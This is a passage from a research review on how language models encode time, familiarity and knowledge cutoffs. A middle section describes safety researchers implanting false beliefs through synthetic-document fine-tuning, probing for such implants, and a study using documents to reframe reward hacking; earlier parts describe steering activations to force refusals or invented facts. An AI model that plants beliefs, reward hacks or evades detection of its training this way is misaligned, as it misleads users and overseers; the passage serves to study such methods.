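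Some units in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown names, across all four subjects. "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a unit for known names, while "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated one for unknown names. The units for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. But an obscure song from 1970 could have the same effect, so this doesn't show that these units record dates.

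Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the model uses this signal. When they strengthened the signal for unknown names, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly every question in their test set, including one about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could produce the signal, it refused much less often. Strengthening the signal for known names made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tried, but the results show that the signal influences whether a model answers.

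The units came from the pre-trained version of Gemma but also controlled refusals in the assistant version. Training the model to admit ignorance seems to have used a signal that was already there. This makes it more plausible that a signal for training order could also affect answers, if it is part of the same scale.

Whether the scale is graded depends on the model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. Probes separated real from invented names in all four model families tested. In the two families with extra training on Polish, the probe's score also rose with the number of visits to the person's or city's Polish Wikipedia page, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other two, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11.

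For two of the Polish models, Brzezinka compared versions from before and after the extra training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This shows that later training can turn a nearly flat signal into a graded one. It is still unclear whether familiarity reflects recency or the amount of exposure, because the extra training came last and also gave the models more text about the same people.

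Brzezinka repeated the intervention on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Moving the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and moving them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to 0%.

A model's activations can reflect how familiar a name is even when the model can't recall facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier experiment on Polish models, even the smallest model's activations separated well-known names from obscure real ones. But under strict grading, that model correctly answered none of the 42 questions about the well-known names, and the largest model correctly answered 19. Activations may likewise contain information on how recently a model trained on a name, even if the model can't recall what it learned.

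### A date for the name or for the fact?

Each row in a table has its own transaction time, so facts about the same person can have different ones. For example, the clerk might record B's date of birth in 2015 and B's election as mayor in 2024. But in the six-stage experiment, the model learned everything about a person in a single stage, so the probes could succeed by detecting when the model learned the person's name, without any information about when it learned each fact.

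Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated the two in another two-stage experiment. Every person now appeared in both stages, but with different questions. In the first stage, the model might learn when somebody was born, and in the second, what they did for a living. The researchers then gave the model the exact questions from its training and trained probes to tell which stage each had appeared in. The probes were right only about 60% of the time. Unlike the signal for names, this weak signal disappeared after training on mixed data.

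This limits how far the signal can serve as a counterpart to transaction time. Suppose a model has trained on A's name for years and then trains on a late report that A has left office. Its activations might show that it has trained on A's name recently, but little about which statement about A is new. To choose between "A is mayor" and "A was mayor", the model would need information about the statement, not only the name.

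### Does the order of pre-training leave a trace?

The six-stage experiments all fine-tuned models of at most 8 billion weights on artificial data, one group at a time. Pre-training is much longer and mixes all the data together. Nobody appears to have repeated the activation experiment on pre-training data or on a much larger model. The closest evidence comes from the probabilities that models assign to their own training text.

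Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted to help a developer prove that somebody else's model derives from their own. They compare a model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which later writing covers older writing but doesn't fully erase it. Their basic test takes many passages xᵢ from the developer's training data, each with its position tᵢ in the training order, and computes

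ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the passage and ρ is the correlation between the two rankings. If the model gives higher probability to later passages, the correlation is positive. Because the developer shuffled the data, a passage's position has nothing to do with its content. A reliable correlation must therefore come from the training order.

They applied this to open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and to other people's fine-tuned versions of them. The correlation was usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was unmistakable over enough passages. It was close to zero when they tested a Pythia model against the training order of a sister model, although the two had trained on much the same text. After training on another 544 billion tokens, an OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the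 data.

*Pythia* (2023), an earlier paper, had instead found almost no effect of training order. It counted how many passages in each training batch the model could reproduce word for word, and the counts varied as they would by chance. The two results are compatible because a very slight increase in a passage's probability will rarely be enough to make the model reproduce it word for word. Such an effect would show up in a correlation over thousands of passages but not in the counts.

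Pre-training order leaves some trace in a model's output, but the trace is far too weak to date a single passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested passages rather than facts, and facts recur in many documents. We don't yet know whether the activations hold a clearer record. An axis from two late fine-tuning stages correctly ordered the earlier ones, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that someone who can fine-tune a model might be able to extract information about the order of its pre-training data, though they did not try this.

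### Could a model detect a belief that somebody has just inserted?

Safety researchers sometimes implant false beliefs in a model, for example to see how it behaves when it believes a test is real use. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it acts and answers as if the claim were true. An implanted claim is among the last things the model learned, so a model with access to the order in which it learned things might treat the claim as less reliable.

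The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers first write a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then generates thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers train the target model on these documents much as in pre-training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

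Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The claims ranged from plausible news after the model's cutoff to absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model would use a claim in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and whether it would defend the claim under pressure.

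The models usually did both, except with the most absurd claims. In one test, the instructions included the warning "You were just finetuned on something false" and a request to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the model's agreement with the implanted claim. A model that had only read the claim in its instructions gave it up much more readily. If the fine-tuned model had any usable information about which beliefs were new, the warning should have helped it identify the false one.

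Probing the model's activations gave mixed results. Slocum and colleagues first trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, and it classified most implanted claims as true. They then tried to build a probe that could find the implants. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and added 20 subjects with no implanted claims. They trained the probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

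The implanted true claims served as a control. Without them, the probe could have found the false claims just by detecting recent training or the style of synthetic documents. Even with this control, it identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. When the researchers left out the true implants, the probe became better at finding false claims about events before the cutoff. The probe can therefore detect something about newly implanted material, at least for some claims. This may be training order or style, since the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

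Slocum and colleagues also asked models directly what false information they had recently learned. After training on the synthetic documents alone, some models named the implanted subject, but they named it about as often when asked about recent true information. They also brought it up when answering questions only distantly related to it. The subject was coming up too easily, and the models weren't recognising it as false.

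Two changes to the training almost removed this ability. The researchers mixed in web pages and began every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. The models then learned to bring up the subject mainly after the marker. But when the researchers asked the model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it still often named the implanted one.

Knowing about the technique did not help models resist the false claims either. In one experiment, a model first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning accepted the claims as readily as before. In another, every document began with a notice that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the absurd claims. The only method that prevented belief in every claim was training on chats whose instructions told the model to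 pretend the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learned the claim as part of a role.

More recent work supports the view that models don't mark claims implanted in them as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B models into the words those activations make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" while the models discussed various claims. When a model had an implanted claim, its activations yielded few such words for that claim and many for other false claims.

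As a side effect, the implants made these models worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger studied models with up to 27 billion weights and think that more capable models may be better at detecting when a claim conflicts with their knowledge.

None of this rules out a signal for recency. The probes and word counts tested for signs of falsehood, but a model could represent a claim as both true and new, as people do when they read the news.

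A failed attempt to implant a belief doesn't prove that the model detected the implant either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to use about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but they did not. The belief may have been too weak to govern the model's behaviour, whether or not the model had any information about where the belief came from.

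### What a probe can read and what the model can use

Outsiders can often see a great deal that the model doesn't mention. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how to find out what somebody has fine-tuned a model on without seeing the data. The method runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five tokens, it subtracts one set of activations from the other,

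δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original),

and averages the result over all the texts. Although the texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the average difference does. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about baking cakes.

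They tested 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 with implanted facts. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent that had these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces.

When the researchers removed the difference, the model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. An outsider can find what is new by comparing the model with its earlier version, but a model in use has no copy of that version to compare itself with. It has only a general bias towards one subject. This could explain why some models can name an implanted subject when asked but can't say whether what they learned about it is true.

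A linear probe needs only one model, but it also needs labelled examples to train on. Its results can also differ widely from the model's answers. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so it could check which facts the data contained. For rare facts, probes on the activations scored 84%, while the models' answers scored 54%. If models often fail to express facts that a probe can find, they may also fail to use a signal about when they learned them.

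Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can access the order of its training. They took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On names left out of this fine-tuning, it answered correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own computations can therefore use the information, as an outside probe can. But the model needed thousands of labelled examples to learn to report it, and the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model uses it unprompted.

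The evidence for familiarity is stronger in this respect, because changing that signal changes whether a model refuses to answer. A comparable experiment for training order would involve training a model first that A is mayor and, in a later stage, that B is, then shifting its activations along the line from recently learned to learned earlier. If the model uses training order to choose between the two, its answer should change from B to A.

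## Are the two times kept apart inside a model?

Models associate many facts with roughly the right years, and a fine-tuned model's activations carry information about which names it trained on recently. But these findings come from separate experiments that each examined only one of the two times. A model that placed both times on a single scale from "old" to "new" could produce both results.

Keeping the two times separate matters when they differ, as when a model trains on an article about a 1950s mayor at the very end. If the model represents both times on a single scale, it might treat the mayor as more current than he was. Separate representations could let it treat the fact as old but recently learned.

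### Why web text makes the times hard to separate

Valid time and publication date are correlated with each other. Both are also correlated with the amount of text about a fact, because people have had less time to write about recent facts. A probe that separates facts about 2005 from facts about 2023 may be detecting any of the three.

The probe may also be detecting style. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that in three large collections of web text, documents became longer and easier to compress over the years, and their mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily further from the first year's. A probe could sort documents by year using these features alone.

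Training order is also confounded with the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually reduce this rate towards the end of training, so a document placed late is both recently learned and learned at a low rate. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted copies of documents at known points in the training of OLMo 2 models. At the end, early copies were about as detectable as later ones, but measurements during training showed that only about 21% of the peak effect survived for the earliest copies, compared with 82% for the latest. The early copies must have started with a stronger effect, which hid the forgetting. How strongly a model remembers a document is therefore a poor guide to when the model trained on it.

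### What the training-order experiment rules out

The six-stage experiment on people with invented names avoids most of these problems, as long as each stage had a similar mix of ancient and modern people. *Fresh in memory* describes the groups as non-overlapping and "otherwise similar", but doesn't say that the split was random. The facts about each person could include dates of birth and death, so a probe might have identified a group by those dates if it contained more ancient people.

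The control experiment that mixed all the groups from the start makes this very unlikely. That model trained on the same facts about the same people, so the probes could still have used any difference in content, but they did no better than guessing.

The signal is therefore not valid time under another name, but the two could still share a scale. Suppose a name's position s depends on both its training stage k and the date v when the person lived:

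s = a·k + b·v.

The average position of group k is then a·k + b·v̄, where v̄ is the group's average date. Since v̄ is about the same for every group, the six averages line up in training order whatever the value of b. The dates only spread out the individual names within each group, and the names did overlap heavily. As a first check, the same data could show whether people from earlier centuries lie closer to the early end of the line than others from the same stage.

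### A test that crosses the two times

A better test would vary the two times independently. Researchers could take facts about office-holders in the 1950s and the 2010s, give the people and places invented names, and teach a model half the facts from each decade in the first stage of training and the other half in the last. All four groups would need the same number of examples and the same style of writing.

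The table shows idealised probe scores under the two hypotheses. For the single scale, it assumes that a later decade and a later stage each add one point.

| Facts | Separate: decade score | Separate: order score | Single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s, taught first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950s, taught last | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2010s, taught first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010s, taught last | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the researchers train a probe for training order on the 1950s facts only, and it learns to label anything scoring above 0.5 "taught last". If the representations are separate, the probe also works on the 2010s facts. If there is a single scale, both groups of 2010s facts score above 0.5, so the probe labels them all "taught last" and is right only half the time.

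A probe for the decade, trained only on facts taught first, would fail in a similar way. If both times share a single scale, 1950s facts taught last score 1, so the probe would classify them as facts from the 2010s. The researchers must keep the original threshold when they test the probes. A new threshold for each decade would hide the failure, because within each decade the facts taught last still score higher than those taught first.

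The results might well fall between these extremes, with two directions that partly overlap. The test is also worth repeating on a model trained from scratch, because an existing model has already learned from text in which the two times are correlated and may have merged them for that reason.

Nobody appears to have published this test, but a related experiment shows how easily order and date can be confused. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained added weights to store facts such as a user's change of preference from Boston to Seattle. Given a question and the current time encoded as numbers, the model was supposed to answer "Boston" for times before the change and "Seattle" for times after it.

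In early tests, the model favoured the new answer after the change in 79% of cases, and shuffling the times reduced this to 28%. The drop could have come from the times themselves or from a code associated with the order in which the facts were written, which the model also received and which shuffling could change. When Siavoshian and colleagues held the code fixed, the model got none of 62 before-and-after pairs right. With the full dated history in the prompt it got 59 right, and with four retrieved records it got all 62.

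The order code may not explain the whole difference. The later test required written answers, whereas the earlier one only compared probabilities. The later test also used a length of time since the change that the researchers had left out of training. Still, the earlier result could not show that the model was using the date, because the order code could change along with the date.

### When the training data name two office-holders

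The two times matter most when a fact has changed. Suppose some of a model's training documents name A as mayor and others name B, and someone asks who the mayor is without giving a date. The model's answer might depend on how many documents name each person, how old the documents are, or which ones the model trained on last.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 20,148 questions based on Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had a reported cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best.

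The model often had newer answers available. Adding "as of year 2022" to the prompt, along with five example questions, raised its F1 score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning it on 2022 answers, without any dates in the text, raised the score to 27.9 on questions it hadn't been fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on 2010 answers made it 2.8 times as good at answering for 2010. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on answers from random years instead, its answers did not become more recent, so the improvement didn't come just from training on the question format.

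Since fine-tuning on some questions changed the answers to others, answers from the same period must have something in common inside the model. This shared feature could be valid time, publication date or the amount of text about the period, but it is unlikely to be training order if the developer shuffled the data in the usual way. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the pre-training data contained too little text about the most recent facts, but couldn't check because the data wasn't public.

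*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside four models with up to 8 billion weights, and tested them on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of government, company chairs and sports coaches. Without a date, the models gave the older holder a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of cases. The smallest model passed the test for knowing the newer holder in only 28% of cases, so the nearly even split doesn't mean that the models knew both names and were undecided.

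Hossain and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which a model could produce the newer name when given a date but preferred the older one without it. These made up 4% to 10% of the cases that passed the knowledge test. Adding a date prefix in these cases produced the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. That success rate doesn't apply to outdated answers in general, because the researchers selected the cases partly by how the model responded to a date.

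Copying activations from a dated question into the undated one at a single upper layer changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. Adding the average difference between dated and undated activations corrected 29% to 62% of the outdated answers, while adding a random direction of the same size corrected 18% to 31%. So some shared direction favours newer office-holders, but part of its effect would come from any disturbance of that size. The direction was also derived from dates in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model represents which name it learned last.

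Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied contradictory facts without dates or a training order. They trained models on two contradictory biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, for example naming different universities, and on consistent biographies of 1,000 others. They compared each model with one trained on only one version of every biography. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both models became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. After that, the model trained on contradictions became less certain as the competing answer gained probability.

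The two versions evidently coexist, and the model selects one late in its computation. Pham and colleagues copied activations from a small Llama model trained without the contradictions into one trained with them. This changed 62% of the answers about invented people but only about 43% of those about real-world facts.

No study in this group independently varied the number of documents, their dates and their training order for the same facts. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of frequency only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. But shuffling prevents training order from systematically favouring either office-holder, so the most plausible reason for many outdated answers is that there is more text about the earlier one.

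### Pre-training in calendar order

Training order can have a much larger effect if a developer doesn't shuffle the data. In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues wrote that one reason models forget older facts when fine-tuned on new text is that standard models have no knowledge of what is "new" and what is "old". Later researchers trained models on text in calendar order. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) started with text up to December 1999 and added later text step by step. *TiC-LM* (2025) used 114 successive releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that models forgot much of the older releases unless training kept including data from them.

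*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (2026) is the largest direct comparison of training in calendar order with training on shuffled text. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues trained two models with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens each from Common Crawl. One received text from 2018 to 2025 in calendar order, and the other received shuffled text from 2020 to 2024. The test had about 7,000 questions whose answers had changed at least twice since 2018. Each question named a year and offered up to four answers, most of them correct for other years.

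The shuffled model did best on facts about 2015 and 2020, and did little better than guessing on facts about 2024. In the calendar-order run, the researchers saved a version of the model after each year of text, and each version did best on the year just before its training ended. The final version scored 38.6% on facts about 2024 and 32.4% on facts about 2020, where guessing would give about 25%. It had partly forgotten the older facts, although its general language ability matched that of the shuffled model. When the researchers mixed text from 2020 into the last part of training, the model recovered some older facts but did worse on 2021 to 2025.

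The runs covered different years, so order was not the only difference between them. The final calendar-order model had also trained on a year of text from 2025, which could help it answer questions about 2024. But the extra year can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier versions also peaked near the end of their own training. Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model favours older facts because the same older pages appear in many releases of Common Crawl.

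Training in calendar order also makes training order match publication date, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Training a model backwards, from 2025 to 2018, would help. If training order determines which version of a fact the model gives, the backwards model should do best on facts from around 2018. If the amount of text determines it, the backwards model should do best on facts from about the same years as the shuffled model does.

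A smaller experiment with invented people shows that training order can also affect whether a model learns valid times at all. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) wrote biographical records for 25,000 people, covering the years 2000 to 2024. Some details, such as birthdays, stayed the same, while others, such as employers, changed. Zhao and Zhu trained small models on the same records, either in calendar order or shuffled. In one version, every record began with its year.

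The calendar-order model mainly answered correctly about facts it had just trained on. After training on later years, it did badly on questions about 2005, even though both the questions and the training records included the year. The shuffled model answered well for all the years tested.

Zhao and Zhu explain this by measuring how much the year helps a model predict the answer. Let I be a person and an attribute, such as somebody's employer, let Y be the year, and let V be the correct value. For any stretch of training data, the benefit of knowing the year is

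R = (lowest loss without Y) − (lowest loss with Y) = MI(V; Y | I).

The loss measures how badly the model predicts V, and the mutual information (MI) measures how much the year reveals about V once I is known. In calendar order, nearby records about a person usually give the same employer, so R is close to zero and learning what the year means would barely reduce the loss. When the records are shuffled, the person's employers from 2005 and 2020 can appear close together, and the model needs the year to tell them apart.

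In these models, training order and valid time partly substitute for each other. A model trained in calendar order can name a person's latest employer by favouring what it learned last, while a model trained on shuffled data has to connect employers with years.

Zhao and Zhu also combined the two methods by shuffling the older records and putting those from 2021 onwards in calendar order. Of the arrangements they compared, only this one produced a model that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. They then continued training a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights on a similar mixture, and its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain must come from training on the relevant records, whatever their order. But the experiments with small models, which used the same records in different orders, show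 that order alone can determine which version of a fact a model gives when the question doesn't state a year.

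## Do models know when their own knowledge ends?

A language model stores no timestamps, so people judge where its knowledge ends by one of three dates, which can be years apart. The reported cutoff is the date the developer publishes, the effective cutoff is the date researchers measure from the model's knowledge, and the self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked.

Researchers testing a model's forecasts have to choose events the model can't have read about, and people asking it about tax need to know which year's rules it learned. The reported cutoff isn't always enough to determine either, because developers define it differently. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinCutBench* that Anthropic's documentation also gives February 2025 as the end of the model's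 reliable knowledge.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' published cutoffs aren't meant to separate training data from test questions, and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past them. The release date is a firmer limit, unless the developer later adds newer information to the model's instructions.

### Dating a model by how well it predicts old pages

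Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined the effective cutoff separately for each source of text, such as Wikipedia. It is the date of the version that the model fits best. They measured the fit by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

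The researchers collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023 and had each model predict the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the model's perplexities and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff. Because the topics stayed the same, differences between months came mainly from the edits.

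Models trained on a collection called the Pile best fitted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched this training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

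One cause was that new web crawls contain old material, such as the many pages in a 2023 crawl that other sites had copied from Wikipedia years earlier. The other was faulty deduplication. The software that developers use to remove repeated documents missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or footnote numbers. Many copies of old versions therefore stayed in the data, while the newest version typically appeared once. The Pile avoided this because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times and used relatively little crawled text. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, had an earlier and less distinct minimum.

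Perplexity dating needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial models don't provide. Its estimates can also be far from the end of the training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports an average gap of 2.71 years across 13 pre-trained models, while estimates based on verb tense were off by an average of 0.85 years. For one OLMo 2 model, perplexity dating gave September 2018, although the data ran to December 2023. The gap is only partly an error, since a model can fit the Wikipedia of 2018 best and still know about events in 2023.

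### Asking about dated events

One method that works on any chatbot is to ask about events in date order and see where the right answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. The researchers used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from news articles, then picked by hand those that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

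The instructions told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500. An algorithm called PELT then divided the scores, in order of event date, into stretches with different averages. It chose the breaks that minimised

(total misfit of the scores to the average of their stretch) + (penalty × number of breaks).

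The penalty stops it from inserting a break at every chance fluctuation. The table shows the results for seven models.

| Model | Reported | Self-reported | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
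| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

The three dates differ most for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to OpenAI. The model gave its own cutoff as two years before that drop. It still tried to answer about two thirds of the questions on events after the drop, mostly without success.

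Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two breaks like these reflect separate phases of training. However, 11 models from nine developers had their first break in the same month, February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many training schedules coincided. The questions may have become harder then, or the models may share a source that has less text from that point on. The last break is better evidence of a cutoff, because it usually comes with a steep fall in the score.

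Refusals can also distort the measurement. If a model has been fine-tuned to decline questions about events after a certain date, its score will fall at that date even if it could have answered correctly. Pęzik and colleagues therefore tracked refusals separately, and found that Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 47% to 95% at the second break. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable events around the world, reports that Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its reported cutoff.

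### Models released in 2026

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of refusals by making models choose one of four answers. Their 9,000 questions cover financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, 200 for each month. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the American market.

They fitted a three-part line to each model's monthly accuracy: a high level, a straight decline and a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the effective cutoff, so a model with full knowledge up to the end of April would get a date in May.

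| Model | Released | Reported cutoff | First month at low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | none found | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | none found | June 2026 |

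The reported and effective cutoffs are much closer here than for many older models. Where they differ, the effective cutoff is later. GPT-6 Astra had evidently learned facts from May, and OpenAI has disclosed that some of its training data dates from as late as August. The effective cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because it ranged from March to June when Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on random samples of the questions.

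Harder questions can't explain the declines. Li and colleagues also tested four older Qwen2.5 models, released before any of the events in the comparison. Between the first and last four months of the test period, their accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, while Astra's fell by 50.

Most of these models don't have a sharp cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall in October 2025 and took eight months to reach its low level. The date also depends on the subject. Haiku 5.5 reached the low level in March for movements of whole markets and in August for economics and policy. Its training data reportedly ended in June, so it could probably infer some of the later answers even though they weren't in that data.

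### What models say about their own cutoff

LLMLagBench includes 23 models with both a developer-reported and a self-reported cutoff. The self-reported date was earlier for 17 of them and the same for six. But a self-reported date can still be later than the effective cutoff, as measured by the last detected break. It was three months later for both Llama 3.3, which gave December 2023, and Kimi K2.

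Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found self-reports that were closer to the developers' dates. They tested four large models on 2,226 American financial facts from 1999 to 2026. They put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above

T = C + ½(B − C),

where B is its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and C is the accuracy of guessing. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. Its reported cutoff was September 2024 and its self-reported cutoff was October. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both repeated their developers' dates exactly, though their accuracy had dropped much earlier. Llama's knowledge of these facts ended in mid-2021, over two years before the break that Pęzik and colleagues found with news questions. A model evidently has different effective cutoffs for different kinds of facts, so no single date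 it gives could be right for all of them.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether models know which individual facts they have learned. They listed each possible answer twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing. They measured accuracy with a separate question that omitted these statements, and they excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. For example, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 but still picked the right figure, $55.51.

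GPT-5 denied knowing almost every fact from after its measured knowledge ended, so it stopped claiming knowledge at about the right date. Before that date, its denials were a poor guide to which individual facts it knew. Llama 3.3, by contrast, kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen close to chance.

Models from 2026 show the same caution. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose among four options, it correctly answered 53.8% of questions about January to September of that year. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 38% of the answers. When Li and colleagues allowed it to answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and nearly all the answers it did give were right. Judging its knowledge of 2026 by how often it chose to answer would therefore greatly underestimate what it knew.

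### Why self-reports tend to be early

People go on writing about an event for years, in later news stories, books, encyclopedia articles and discussions. When a developer collects training data, most of the text that will eventually exist about the last few months is still unwritten. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this text accumulates with a half-life of 12 months. The share that exists m months after an event is then

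1 − 2^(−m/12),

which is 16% after three months, 50% after 12 and 88% after 36. A model with data up to June 2024 would have trained on 88% of the eventual text about June 2021 but only 16% of that about March 2024. If it placed its cutoff where the amount of text falls to half the usual level, it would answer June 2023, a year too early.

Some evidence supports the premise that models have thin knowledge of recent months. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche", and the slow decline in Haiku 5.5's accuracy fits this too. In the two stages of OLMo 2's pre-training data, which ends in 2023, the years that appear most often after the word "In" are 2008 and 2010. But a half-life of 12 months can't explain a peak that far back, because over 95% of the text about 2019 would have existed by the end of 2023.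 Old pages that survive in new crawls probably contribute to the peak.

Even if the premise is right, a model may not work out its cutoff from the amount of text, and may instead repeat a date from its fine-tuning data. Developers often use an existing model to write example answers for a new one, and if those examples mention a cutoff, it is likely to be the older model's. Web pages about AI assistants in the training data also describe earlier models.

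The cutoff dates that models give suggest that some of this copying happens. September 2021 was the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat 3.5 gave that month as their own cutoff, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of its two recorded answers. If thin recent data were the cause, each model would give a date earlier than its own cutoff, and models with different cutoffs would be unlikely to give the same month.

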